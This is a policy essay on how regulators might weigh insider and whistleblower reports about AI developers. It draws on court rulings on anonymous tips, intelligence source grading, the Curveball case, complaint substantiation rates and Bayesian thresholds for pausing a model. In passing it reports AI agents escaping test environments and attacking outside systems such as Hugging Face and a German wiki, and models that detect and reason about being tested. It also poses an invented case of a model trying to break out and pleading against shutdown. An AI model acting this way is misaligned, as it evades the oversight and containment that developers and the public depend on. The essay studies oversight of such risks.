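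Transluce also found activity on the sites of other federal agencies and five states, but could not clearly trace all of it to OpenAI. An employee who had reported in August that agents were "hacking the US government" would have been partly right. But as far as anyone has shown, an official who shut down the company over that report would have been reacting to a failed hack and some unexpected reading of public data.

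The campaigners' argument that only employees may be able to spot a danger is weaker once agents start affecting other people's computers, because victims and outside researchers can find traces there. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge, as 杨 notes. Insiders seem more important for revealing dangers still confined to a company, and for establishing what the company knew and when.

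### Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The posts had 169 million views within days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

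The posts make one claim about what people at Anthropic believe and another about the danger itself, and colleagues backed up the first almost at once. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that another employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that this could happen in the next few years. Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, while publishing a plan to keep building. So Coxon was right about what many people at Anthropic believe, but agreement among close colleagues does little to settle whether that belief is right.

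Coxon offered little evidence that either company had broken a rule or hidden an incident. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months. His most concrete observation was that models now detect when they are being tested and reason about it. This deserves officials' attention because a model that behaves well only during tests could pass a safety evaluation and still be dangerous.

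Some of the later argument was about Coxon rather than AI. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which counts against the idea that he was promoting the company, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. The news outlet Pirate Wires, citing unnamed sources, alleged that a public relations firm that represents prominent AI safety advocates had booked his interviews (reposted by SmokingJoe, 2026, in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*). Coxon had said that he was not working with any outside organization. If the allegation is true, he was less than candid about having help, and an official might reasonably check his other statements more carefully, but the forecast would be no more or less likely to come true.

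Coxon testified to the New York City Council on October 5. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had invited him, and Anthropic was due to send Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Legislators could ask the company how it would notice that it was cutting corners, but an emergency order would have had no particular model to stop. One senior House Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong. Nobody can yet prove either of them right, because the decade has three years left.

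David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, made a narrower complaint when he explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic in October. He argued that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" and that this approach no longer works now that its models are so capable. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that his main example was OpenAI's failure to stop its agents from going rogue in testing.

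OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, improving live monitoring and working more with outside testers. Those plans suggest that the company saw room for improvement in the area Robinson criticized, though they do not show that he was right about the company as a whole. That same week, OpenAI canceled the launch of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed the company's own safety tests. The cancellation could be cited as proof that the safeguards work, but it could also prompt questions about why the model got so far. Because of his job, Robinson would have been a very useful witness for an investigation of a particular launch. But his essay alone gave a regulator nothing new to halt, because the incident it relied on was already public.

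### How specific and general claims fared

Later evidence has generally supported the specific claims about safeguards and incidents. OpenAI confirmed the 2023 breach, the July attack supported the two employees' worry about monitoring, and outside researchers documented the takeover of the German wiki. Disputes over these reports are mostly about motive or scale, such as whether lawyers resisted an investigation or how exposed OpenAI was to foreign spies.

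Claims about what a model is, or what it will lead to, have a weaker record. Nobody has found good evidence for Lemoine's claim. The researchers who reportedly wrote about Q* seem to have been right that the work was important, but the danger was not imminent. It is too early to judge Coxon's forecast. Such claims may still be true, and if AI does become uncontrollable in 2029, Coxon's warning will have been far more important than any report about a wiki.

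This comparison is weak evidence. It covers fewer than ten reports, most of them about one company, and the way they became public probably makes the specific ones look more reliable than they are. Reporters had reason to look for ignored warnings at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. If ten other employees had sent similar e-mails about tests in which nothing went wrong, newspapers probably would not have covered them. A mistaken claim that a chatbot has feelings becomes world news, but when a report about a monitor or a log file is mistaken, a colleague usually explains the mistake and the report goes no further.

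True reports can also stay out of public view. A manager may fix the problem quietly, or ignore it without any harm resulting. Employees may also keep quiet to protect themselves. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing their shares. In October 2026 it fired three safety researchers, according to NPR. They say it was punishing them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers, which the company denies. Because of the missing cases, the true success rate of insider reports could be higher or lower than the public cases suggest, and nobody can calculate it from those cases alone.

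The cases give firmer support to the more modest conclusion that someone can usually settle a specific claim with existing records. An official who receives such a claim can expect to learn fairly soon whether it is true, and can choose a response that is easy to reverse if it isn't. The table leaves out the incidents involving Medicare and US government websites because no insider report about them is public.

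| Kind of claim | Report | What was later found | If a regulator had acted at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed incident | OpenAI's 2023 breach | OpenAI confirmed that it had told staff and the board, but not the public | Right to inspect; halting training would have had little point |
| Concealed incident | OpenAI's silence about the German wiki | Researchers documented the edits; OpenAI admitted that its reporting needed to improve | Right to demand records; probably too late to protect the wiki |
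| Missing safeguard | Two employees' e-mails about monitoring | Agents under test attacked Hugging Face months later | Right to inspect and require monitoring, though this might not have prevented the attack |
| Missing safeguard | Aschenbrenner's memo about foreign spies | A hacker had got in, but there is no public evidence that a foreign state had | Right to inspect; wrong to assume that a state had stolen secrets |
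| Dangerous capability | The reported Q* letter | The research was important, but no catastrophe followed; the board may not have received the letter | Wrong to halt the project as an immediate danger |
| A model's nature | Lemoine on LaMDA | Nobody has produced good evidence of sentience | Wrong to halt the model |
| General warning | Coxon's resignation | Colleagues confirmed that they shared the fear; the forecast is still open | No particular model or activity to stop |
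| General warning | Robinson's resignation | OpenAI promised better monitoring; the wider criticism remains a matter of judgment | Right to interview Robinson; nothing new to halt |

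## Judging the reporter and the claim

On the first day, an official may have only the report and perhaps one phone call with the person who sent it. That is often enough to decide whether to send inspectors or ask another question first. It helps to consider separately whether the person is likely to know the truth and tell it, and whether this particular claim is likely to be true, because an honest engineer can misread a log, and a log can be genuine even if the engineer who hands it over is resentful.

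### What to ask about a report

The official should ask how the reporter knows about the event. Someone who watched a test can describe what happened and answer questions about it, but someone who heard about it secondhand can only repeat the story, and retelling tends to drop the qualifications. For example, "the model tried to reach an outside server and the firewall stopped it" easily becomes "the model tried to escape". Hearsay is still useful if it leads to a witness, so the official should ask who that witness is.

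The reporter must also have been in a position to see what they describe. A developer may let only a few people read the transcripts of a dangerous test, so it is fair to ask which system the reporter logged in to and what their job allowed them to open. A salesperson who describes a training run in detail may be telling the truth, but should be able to explain how they saw it.

Expertise matters more the further a conclusion goes beyond the observation. Anyone on the staff can reliably report that a monitoring screen has been blank since June, but judging whether a transcript would help a novice grow a virus takes a biologist. An official can accept what a reporter saw and still doubt the conclusion. Blake Lemoine's LaMDA transcript, for example, was real, but it could not support his conclusion that LaMDA was sentient.

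Detail helps most when somebody could prove it wrong. If a worker writes that the monitor has been off for the code-editing agents since June 3, an inspector could check the company's settings and disprove a false claim within a day, so a liar has good reason to avoid making it. "Security here is a joke" is too vague to refute. The detail should also be something outsiders don't know, since a model's code name is no proof of access once newspapers have printed it.

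Documents need the same scrutiny as people. In October 2002 US intelligence agencies obtained copies of papers about an agreement for Niger to supply Iraq with uranium. The agencies already doubted the deal, but took about six months to examine the papers properly. The United Nations' nuclear inspectors recognized the papers as forgeries immediately after receiving copies. One paper mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. A screenshot of a chat is much easier to fake than a government contract, so an official should ask for the original file, or at least for the date, the channel and the names of the people in the conversation. Even a genuine message can mislead if the messages that explain it are left out.

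A reporter who tells the story twice should give roughly the same dates and the same order of events. Small corrections are normal, but a story that becomes more alarming each time someone important listens is a worse sign. The best evidence of consistency is something the reporter wrote before any dispute began, like the e-mails that two OpenAI employees sent months before the Hugging Face attack.

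The last consideration is what the reporter would lose by lying. An employee who signs a statement risks their career, and one who knowingly makes a false report also loses the protection of SB 53. These risks discourage deliberate lies but do little to prevent honest mistakes. People give up jobs and fortunes for mistaken beliefs, so a resignation is better evidence that the reporter is sincere than that the report is accurate.

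Few reports would do well on every question. American courts once required tips to pass two of these tests separately, but the Supreme Court abandoned the requirement as unworkable.

### How American courts judge a tip

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, so judges often have to decide whether a stranger's tip gave the police enough reason to act. An order against an AI developer would rest on other law but raise the same problem.

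In May 1978 the police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an anonymous letter accusing a local couple, Lance and Sue Gates, of living off drug sales. According to the letter, Sue was about to drive to Florida and leave the car there for someone to load with drugs, and Lance would fly down a few days later to drive it home. A detective found that Lance had booked a flight. Federal agents watched him land, go to a motel room registered in his wife's name and set off north the next morning with a woman, in a car with his license plate. A judge approved a search based on this evidence, and the police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the trunk.

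The Illinois courts threw out the evidence because they believed a tip had to show both how the informant knew and why anyone should trust the informant, and the letter did neither. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court majority agreed that the letter was not enough on its own, but told judges to consider all the circumstances together instead of applying the two requirements separately, and to ask whether there is a "fair probability" that a search will find evidence. Strength on one point can make up for weakness on another. Here the detective's work made up for what the letter lacked, because someone who correctly predicts a couple's odd travel plans is more likely to be right about the reason for them. The writer was wrong, though, that Sue would fly home. She rode back with her husband.

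*Alabama v. White* (1990) was a closer case. An anonymous caller told police that a woman would leave a certain apartment building, get into a brown station wagon with a broken taillight and drive to Dobey's Motel with about an ounce of cocaine in an attaché case. Officers saw a woman leave the building empty-handed, get into the car and drive the most direct route toward the motel, and they stopped her just before she reached it. The Supreme Court upheld the stop, partly because police need less evidence for a brief stop than for a search. Justice Byron White reasoned for the majority that few people could have known where she was about to go, though anyone could have described her parked car. The dissenters replied that she might have worked the evening shift at the motel, and that a neighbor could know her routine without knowing what was in her case.

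The officers found marijuana in the case, but the only cocaine they found was three milligrams in the woman's purse. The caller had reported nearly ten thousand times as much. An AI insider could likewise be right that something happened but far off about how serious it was.

In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the US Supreme Court ruled that an anonymous tip did not justify a search, even though the tip had proved true. The caller told the Miami-Dade police that a young black male in a plaid shirt, standing at a particular bus stop, was carrying a gun. Officers found three young men there, searched the one in the plaid shirt, who was 15, and took a gun from his pocket. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that finding the gun could not justify the search afterwards. The caller's description was enough to identify the boy, but anyone who saw him at the bus stop could have given it, so it did not show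 that the caller knew anything about a hidden gun.

An official could easily make the same mistake with a report from an AI company. Suppose the reporter correctly names a project, its building and its manager. This suggests that the reporter works at the company, but perhaps a thousand other people do too, and most of them know nothing about the test in question. It would mean much more if the reporter wrote on Monday that the team would restart a suspended training run on Wednesday night with one monitor switched off, and the team then did so.

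Florida had asked the Court to relax the rule for guns because they are dangerous. Ginsburg refused, since anyone could then have an enemy searched with one phone call, but she left open whether the police would need the same reliability before acting on a report of a bomb. A report that a model could help someone kill thousands of people is more like a report of a bomb than a report of a gun. But Ginsburg's worry about false calls also applies, because a rival company would gain far more from a false alarm than a spiteful neighbor. The size of the danger is a good reason to ask these questions faster, and perhaps to accept weaker answers, but not to skip them.

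In *Navarette v. California*, a 911 caller reported that a silver Ford pickup had run her off the road, and gave its license plate. A highway patrol officer found the truck about 18 minutes after the call, followed it for five minutes without seeing any bad driving, then stopped it and discovered 30 pounds of marijuana. Justice Clarence Thomas (2014), writing for a majority of five, gave three reasons to believe the caller: she was describing her own experience, she had called soon afterwards, and the 911 system makes it possible to trace liars. Justice Antonin Scalia (2014), dissenting, answered that claiming to be an eyewitness does nothing to show that the claim is true, and that five minutes of faultless driving was evidence against the caller's claim.

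Scalia has a point, because anyone can write "I saw it myself". A claim to first-hand knowledge is most valuable when an official can question the person making it. An eyewitness should be able to say who else was there and what happened next, and someone inventing the story will find it harder to keep those answers consistent.

The police found drugs or a gun in all four cases, which is why there was a prosecution to appeal. Searches that find nothing rarely reach the Supreme Court. The rulings are therefore useful for finding reasons to trust or doubt a tip, but not for estimating how often tips are true.

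### Grading the source and the information separately

Intelligence agencies give each report a letter for the source and a number for the information. Defense and security agencies have widely used this system, called the Admiralty Code, since the 1940s (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025). The table summarizes a 2003 NATO version in *STANAG 2511*, with definitions from Dragos.

| Source | Information |
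|---|---|
| A: completely reliable, tried and trusted | 1: confirmed by a source that is certainly separate |
| B: usually reliable, with some doubt in a particular case | 2: probably true, judging by earlier reports that may not be independent |
| C: fairly reliable, used occasionally | 3: possibly true; unconfirmed, but does not conflict with known behavior |
| D: not usually reliable, wrong more often than right | 4: doubtful; tends to conflict with known behavior |
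| E: unreliable | 5: improbable; contradicts earlier reports or known behavior |
| F: impossible to judge, because the source is new | 6: impossible to judge, because there is nothing to compare it with |

Most people who report on an AI company will do so only once, so nearly all of them start at F. F means that nobody knows how reliable the source is, so it is better than E even though it comes last in the list. A new source with confirmed information gets F1, and an official should take that report very seriously.

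Graders are supposed to choose the letter for the source and the number for the information independently, but research going back to the 1960s suggests that they often don't. They rarely rate a trusted source's information as doubtful or an unreliable source's information as probably true, and they seem to use the letter as a clue to the number. Most reports reportedly end up as B2, perhaps because that grade makes a report sound useful without committing the grader to much. A regulator could help keep the two grades independent by having one official grade the claim with the reporter's name and history removed, while a colleague looks into the reporter.

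Another weakness of the numbers, which matters more for AI than for armies, is that grades 3 to 5 depend on whether a claim fits what people already know about the target's behavior. Models keep doing things no model has done before. If an employee had reported in May 2026 that test agents had turned a German programmers' wiki into their own message board, a careful grader might have called the claim improbable. A better grade for such an unfamiliar claim is 6, with a note to reassess it as soon as there is something to compare it with.

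### Curveball

The case of an Iraqi informant known as Curveball shows how a single source can come to look like many. CBS News later identified him as Rafid Ahmed Alwan, who had arrived at a German refugee center in 1999, according to the National Security Archive. He claimed to be a chemical engineer and told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories.

The Germans questioned him and passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the Pentagon's agency for human sources, but would not let American officers interview him. One reason they gave was that he spoke no English. In May 2000 they allowed an American official a single meeting to check whether the source had been exposed to a biological agent. The official found that he spoke English very well and seemed to have a hangover.

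Between January 2000 and September 2001 the Pentagon's service circulated almost 100 reports from him. The service saw itself as only a conduit and left analysts to decide whether he was believable. The analysts could tell that his technical descriptions were plausible, but had no way to establish that he had been where he claimed. In October 2002 the intelligence agencies still stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, and attributed the claim about mobile factories to multiple sources.

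Three other people had mentioned such factories, in one report each. Officials had already judged one of them a fabricator, but nobody had withdrawn his report, so analysts went on using it. Another retracted his story after the war. Almost everything else came from Curveball, whose reports naturally tended to agree with one another. Similar confusion arose elsewhere in the CIA's work on Iraq. In 2004 The New York Times reported on a speech by Jami Miscik, who led the agency's analysts, about cases in which a single source had appeared under different descriptions, so that an analyst could easily have mistaken one person for two.

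Curveball did give a detail that somebody could prove wrong. He described the route trailers took in and out of one site, and in 2001 two foreign intelligence services pointed out that images showed a wall across it. The analysts set this aside, reasoning that Iraq was known for deception and might have put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. In December 2002 a CIA officer objected that the supposed corroboration showed only that Curveball had been to the place, not that he knew about any weapons there. Ginsburg had found the same gap in the tip about the plaid shirt. The officer lost the argument, and Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the mobile factories to the UN Security Council in February 2003, about six weeks before the invasion of Iraq.

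Investigators found no mobile weapons program. Curveball's former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the program began. Travel records showed he was abroad when he said he had witnessed a fatal accident at a weapons plant. When the CIA questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall.

A regulator could mistake one person's account for several independent reports. In a single week, a reporter, a campaign group, a lawyer and a member of Congress might each call about a dangerous model, and all four might have heard about it from the same engineer. The official should ask each caller where the story came from before counting the calls as separate evidence, and should insist on speaking to the engineer, because a lawyer's summary may leave out the engineer's hesitations.

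An official who already suspects a cover-up can take missing logs as proof that someone deleted them and complete logs as proof that someone tampered with them. It would help to ask the reporter which records should exist and what they should show, and to write down the answers before anyone looks at the records.

### Motive

The CIA came to suspect that Curveball had lied to win permanent asylum. Before the war, one of its officers had noticed that he was more forthcoming while he still needed help with resettlement. His wish for asylum was a good reason to check his story more carefully, but it could not show that the story was false, since honest refugees want asylum too.

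Being paid does not disqualify an informant either. In *Gates*, the U.S. Supreme Court discussed a 1959 case in which an informant sold tips to the narcotics bureau for small sums. He correctly predicted that a man named Draper would step off a train from Chicago in a light-colored raincoat, walking fast and carrying heroin. The *Gates* majority added that an explicit first-hand account deserves extra weight even when there is some doubt about the informant's motives.

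A reporter's motive is most useful as a guide to what might be wrong with the report. Someone with a grievance may know a great deal and still interpret everything a manager did in the worst possible way. Dates can help show whether a grievance explains a complaint. If an employee complained about a missing monitor in April and the company fired them in June, anger about the firing cannot explain the complaint. If the reporter has gone to work for a competitor, selective evidence is probably a bigger risk than invented evidence, so the official should ask for the whole document or conversation. A reward that depends on the size of a penalty encourages people to report true information, but also to exaggerate it.

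A strong belief that AI could kill everyone is harder to deal with, because the people who hold it are usually sincere. They may see deception in a transcript where a colleague would see a bug. But such beliefs are a common reason for taking a job in AI safety, and a regulator who discounted everyone with them would lose many of the best-placed witnesses. It makes more sense to give the transcript to an expert who doesn't share the belief and see whether the expert reaches the same conclusion.

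None of these motives makes a document false. A genuine and complete server log contains the same entries no matter who hands it over. The company has motives too. A developer about to release a model stands to lose a lot of money if officials believe the report, so they should check its denial as carefully as the report itself.

### Anonymity

Anonymity protects liars as well as honest reporters who fear retaliation. Justice Anthony Kennedy, concurring in Florida v. J.L. (2000), wrote that a truly anonymous informant "can lie with impunity". An official also cannot ask an anonymous writer how they know, or tell whether two letters came from two people. Two anonymous letters that agree should therefore count as one source until there is evidence of separate origins.

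A reporter can be partly anonymous. Kennedy suggested that an unnamed caller who had been right on two earlier nights would deserve more trust on the third. An online channel that lets a reporter keep the same pseudonym allows them to build that kind of record, and lets officials send follow-up questions. Usually it is better still for the reporter to give their name to the regulator but not to the company. The reporter then has something to lose by lying, and the company will find it harder to identify someone to punish.

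Scalia pointed out in the pickup case that the chance of being traced deters only callers who know about it. A regulator could tell every reporter that it can identify them and that deliberate lies have consequences, but this would also scare off some honest people who are unsure of what they saw.

### Two reports about one model

Suppose that two reports about the same unreleased model reach a regulator on a Monday in November. Both are invented.

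A product designer at the company sends the regulator a signed letter. The designer writes that the model "tried to break out" last week and begged the engineers not to shut it down, and that people on the safety team were in tears. The designer heard this from two friends on that team, believes the company will release the model on Friday, and pleads with the regulator to stop the release.

A network engineer at the same company sends a four-line report. On November 12, test job 7731 opened 14 connections to an address outside the test network. Change 20518 had switched off the firewall rule that should have blocked them. Someone closed security ticket 4410 the next morning without comment. The engineer was on shift and has attached the log entries. A phone call establishes that the engineer recently missed a promotion and is leaving for a competitor.

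| Question | Designer | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| How do they know? | Heard it from two friends | Read the log on shift |
| Could they have seen it? | Apparently not | Yes, as part of the job |
| Relevant expertise | Little | Good on networks, less on how models behave |
| Details someone could prove wrong | The Friday release | A date and three record numbers |
| Documents | None | Log entries |
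| Consistency | Only one account so far | Only one account, but the log entries should date from the event |
| What would a lie cost? | A career; the letter is signed | A career; the regulator knows the name |
| Motive | Fear of what AI may do | A grievance and a new employer |
| NATO grade | F3 | F3 |

The two reports get the same grade. Neither person has reported before, so both are rated F. Both claims are rated "possibly true" because neither conflicts with known behavior. Test agents at several companies have already reached outside systems. An official who saw only the grade would have no reason to start with one report over the other, so the answers to the other questions need to stay in the file with it.

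Those answers strongly favor the engineer, despite the worse motives. Inspectors could ask for three numbered records that afternoon. If the engineer had written anonymously, the grade would be the same and the numbers would be just as easy to look up. But the engineer has not shown that the model is dangerous. Nothing in the four lines rules out the possibility that job 7731 was downloading a software update.

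The designer's claim is far more serious, and the Friday release makes it urgent. The next step is to call the designer back and ask the two friends to speak to the regulator themselves. If they watched the test, they may be better witnesses than the engineer, because they could describe what the model was trying to do.

An official who has both reports can treat them as confirming each other, and raise the grade to F1, only if it is certain that they have separate origins. The friends may have heard about the connections from the engineer, in which case the regulator has only one witness, and the friends' report is a dramatic rumor about what the engineer saw.

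## How probable the danger is after one report

An official needs at least a rough probability to choose between waiting, pausing a model for a few days and halting it for months, and a grade such as F3 does not provide one. One possible source is other industries, where investigators have counted how often complaints turn out to be true.

### How often investigators confirm a complaint

A substantiation rate is the share of investigated reports that the investigator finds wholly or partly true. Nobody has published one for AI developers. Nuclear power is probably the nearest comparison, since it is a dangerous technology whose workers can complain directly to a federal regulator. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*, the agency received 261 allegations that year, most containing one to three concerns. From 2020 through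 2024, it substantiated about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of concerns about other users of radioactive material, such as fuel plants and hospitals. The rates for 2024 alone were lower, at 18% and 39%, but some of that year's concerns were still open.

License holders, rather than whistleblowers, raised 48% of the 2024 concerns about willful or careless rule-breaking, and a company has little reason to invent such concerns.

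A substantiated concern may also be minor. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission list covering January 2020 to November 2024 includes 30 allegations with at least one substantiated concern about the two new reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia. The commission's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response* shows that only three of these led to a violation, an order or some other official action. At the South Texas plant, five out of six did. An official who took 22% as the chance that a reactor was dangerous would greatly overestimate the danger.

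The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) confirms fewer complaints. The Seattle Times analyzed 728 complaints received from 2020 through 2023 and found that the FAA found violations in about 8.5% of them, as Walsh reported in the aviation magazine Flying. The FAA dismissed nearly 40% before any fact-finding, often because the complaints contained too little information or repeated an earlier allegation. Excluding those raises the rate to about 14%. The FAA disputed parts of the analysis and said that it investigates more complaints than the newspaper claimed. Schweller (2025), in *Report Details FAA’s “Overwhelmed System” for Airline Safety Whistleblowers*, quotes the newspaper's caution that nobody can know how many of the dismissed complaints were meritless.

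An agency can act on a complaint even after rejecting it. A whistleblower warned that slow medical reviews of pilots and air traffic controllers were creating a safety risk. The FAA called the risk unsubstantiated, but it increased its medical officers from 52 to 78. The Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures by federal employees, disagreed with the FAA's conclusion, according to AVweb's *Whistleblower Prompts FAA Medical Review Changes*.

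Companies confirm a larger share of the reports they receive through their own channels. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports to 4,052 organizations that use NAVEX's reporting software. The median organization substantiated 44% of its reports in 2025. That figure excludes reports with too little information to judge, which partly explains why it is so much higher than the FAA's. Rates varied from 8% to 83% across organizations, even without the top and bottom tenth.

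The subject of the report also made a large difference. Investigators substantiated 83% of reports of an imminent threat to people, animals or property, but only 16% of reports of retaliation. The 83% figure offers limited support for emergency orders against AI developers, because NAVEX's examples of such threats are an assault or the threat of one. Witnesses can often confirm that a colleague threatened someone, but not, in the same way, that a model will be dangerous once the company releases it.

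### Why none of these rates fits AI

The published substantiation rates range from 8.5% to 83%, so an official could find one to support almost any decision. None of these systems confirms nearly all of its reports, or so few that an official could safely ignore them. It is hard to conclude anything more precise from the rates, partly because they depend on who judges the reports.

The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than two million internal reports at over 1,000 public companies (*Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019). Managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate a second-hand report than a first-hand one. Stubben and Welch suggested that many first-hand reports are petty personal complaints, while people rarely call a hotline over a trivial wrong to someone else. People with first-hand knowledge of something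 serious may also stay quiet because they took part in it.

In later experiments, reported in *Not just hearsay and rumor*, Stubben, Burris and colleagues (2024) found that managers suspect first-hand reporters of self-interest and assume that only legitimate concerns get passed along. Some of the gap may come from these beliefs rather than from the truth of the reports. The gap is a good reason not to dismiss hearsay, but it does not make hearsay better evidence about a particular test. Stubben and Welch themselves presume that an eyewitness describes any given event more accurately.

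A long list of complaints is also poor evidence that a company is dangerous. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) found that companies with more internal reports faced fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits. *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting* (Welch, 2020) gives the difference as 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less in settlements. This is only a correlation, and well-run companies may encourage more reports. But a regulator who counted every complaint against the company would penalize the developers whose staff feel free to speak.

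Research on fraud works in the opposite direction, from alleged frauds back to whoever exposed them. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and filtered out small companies and weak cases, which left 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They then searched about 800 news articles per case to find who first brought it to light. Employees did so in 17% of cases, auditors in 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission in 7%. They credited only whoever came first, so for Enron they chose a regional edition of The Wall Street Journal over Sherron Watkins, whom the press called the whistleblower.

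The paper's sample, like the public cases about AI, leaves out accusations that led nowhere. It therefore cannot show how often an employee who alleges fraud is right, which an official with a new report needs to know.

AI also lacks the written standards that make many complaints easy to judge. A nuclear inspector can compare a pump with its specification, but there is no agreed standard for how much help with a virus is too much. Investigators have checked very few claims that an unreleased model is dangerous, so there is little evidence of how often such claims are true.

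### From a first guess to a probability

A regulator can still reason carefully with invented numbers if everyone remembers they are invented. Every figure in the calculations from here on is illustrative unless it comes from a named source.

Suppose the regulator believes, before any report arrives, that 2% of unreleased models of a certain type have a particular dangerous flaw. This 2% is the prior. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a given report is if the model has the flaw than if it does not.

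Suppose 20 of 1,000 such models have the flaw. Insiders would send a report like this one about 40% of the flawed models and 2% of the sound ones, so the likelihood ratio is 40 divided by 2, or 20. The regulator can expect 8 reports about flawed models and roughly 20 about sound ones, so any one report has an 8 in 28 chance of being right, or about 29%. Most of the reports are false alarms because sound models outnumber flawed ones by 49 to 1.

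The same calculation is shorter with odds:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

A probability of 2% is odds of 2 to 98, or about 0.02. Multiplying by 20 gives about 0.41, and dividing 0.41 by 1.41 turns the odds back into a probability of 29%.

If another worker then independently reports the same flaw, with a likelihood ratio of 10, the odds rise to about 4.1 and the probability to 80%. If the other worker is only repeating the first, the new report was just as likely to arrive whether or not the flaw exists. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1 and the probability stays at 29%, so an official who treated the report as independent would overestimate the probability nearly threefold.

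The answer depends heavily on the prior, as the table shows.

| Prior | After one weak report (ratio 5) | After one good report (ratio 20) | After a good report and an independent one (20 × 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1% | 4% | 29% |
| 2% | 9% | 29% | 80% |
| 10% | 36% | 69% | 96% |

A substantiation rate, such as the 22% for reactor concerns, is already the chance that a concern is at least partly true once somebody has raised it. Using that rate as the prior and then updating on the report would count the report twice. An official who starts from such a rate should adjust only for what makes this report better or worse than a typical one. NAVEX's figures give a rough idea of how large an adjustment might be. The median organization substantiated 50% of named reports and 34% of anonymous ones, so the odds of substantiation were about twice as high for named reports. Some of that difference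 probably comes from what the reports are about, because people rarely report imminent threats anonymously and investigators usually confirm those reports.

The likelihood ratio also depends on how many people could have sent a false report. Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly announcing this year that a model is out of control. The chance that at least one does so is about 39%. Even if a real loss of control were certain to produce such an announcement, the ratio would be only about 2.5.

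A report is stronger evidence if it contains details that only a dozen people could know. If each of them has a 0.01% chance of sending a false report, the chance that any of them does is about 0.12%. Even if a real danger would prompt one of them to speak only 10% of the time, a report is over 80 times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't. A regulator should therefore ask how many people could have written the report, as well as how honest its author seems.

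### How high the probability must be

Whether 29% is enough depends on what the regulator wants to do. Let p be the probability that the claim is true. Let B be the net benefit of acting now if it is true, and C the net loss from acting if it is false. The expected benefit of acting is p × B, and the expected loss is (1 − p) × C. Acting is worthwhile when the benefit is larger, which happens when:

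p > C / (B + C)

B includes only harm that the order would prevent. If a model has already copied its weights to someone else's server, shutting down the original may prevent very little harm, even if the report is true. B also excludes harm that the company would have prevented by stopping on its own. C includes all the harm a mistaken order would cause, from idle computers to a competitor's lead.

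Suppose B is 9. A short pause does little harm if the claim is false, so suppose C is 1. The regulator should then pause the model if the probability is above 1/10, or 10%. A halt of several months does more harm, so suppose C is 6 for that, which makes the threshold 6/15, or 40%. One good report puts the probability at 29%, which justifies the pause but not the long halt. An independent second report raises it to 80%, which would justify either.

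The example gives both orders the same benefit, B, which is reasonable only if the regulator can extend the pause when the claim holds up. If the pause had to end on a fixed day whatever investigators found, it might only postpone the harm, and its B would be much smaller.

Following the rule means accepting many false alarms. If a regulator paused a model whenever the probability of danger after a report was 29%, there would be no danger about seven times in ten, but each pause would still have been the right decision. Officials would do well to explain this before the first pause, because newspapers and the company will judge the decision by how it turned out.

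### Whether to wait a day

A regulator can also have inspectors check the claim before deciding. With the numbers above, pausing at once is worth 0.29 × 9 − 0.71 × 1, or about 1.9. If inspectors could settle the question in one day, waiting for them would avoid the loss from a false alarm, but if the claim is true, some of the harm might happen during that day.

If a day's delay would lose a tenth of the benefit, waiting is worth 0.29 × 8.1, or about 2.3, which is more than pausing at once. If it would lose half, waiting is worth only 1.3. The two options are equal when the delay would lose about 27% of the benefit. These figures assume that inspectors make no mistakes. If they would miss one real danger in ten and wrongly confirm one false alarm in ten, the regulator should wait only if the delay would lose less than about 16% of the benefit.

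How soon the harm could happen therefore matters as much as how probable it is. If the only danger comes from a release on Friday, a regulator who gets the report on Monday loases almost nothing by checking it for three days, and can still block the release on Thursday night. If the model is running now and can reach the internet, the same report may justify a pause within the hour.

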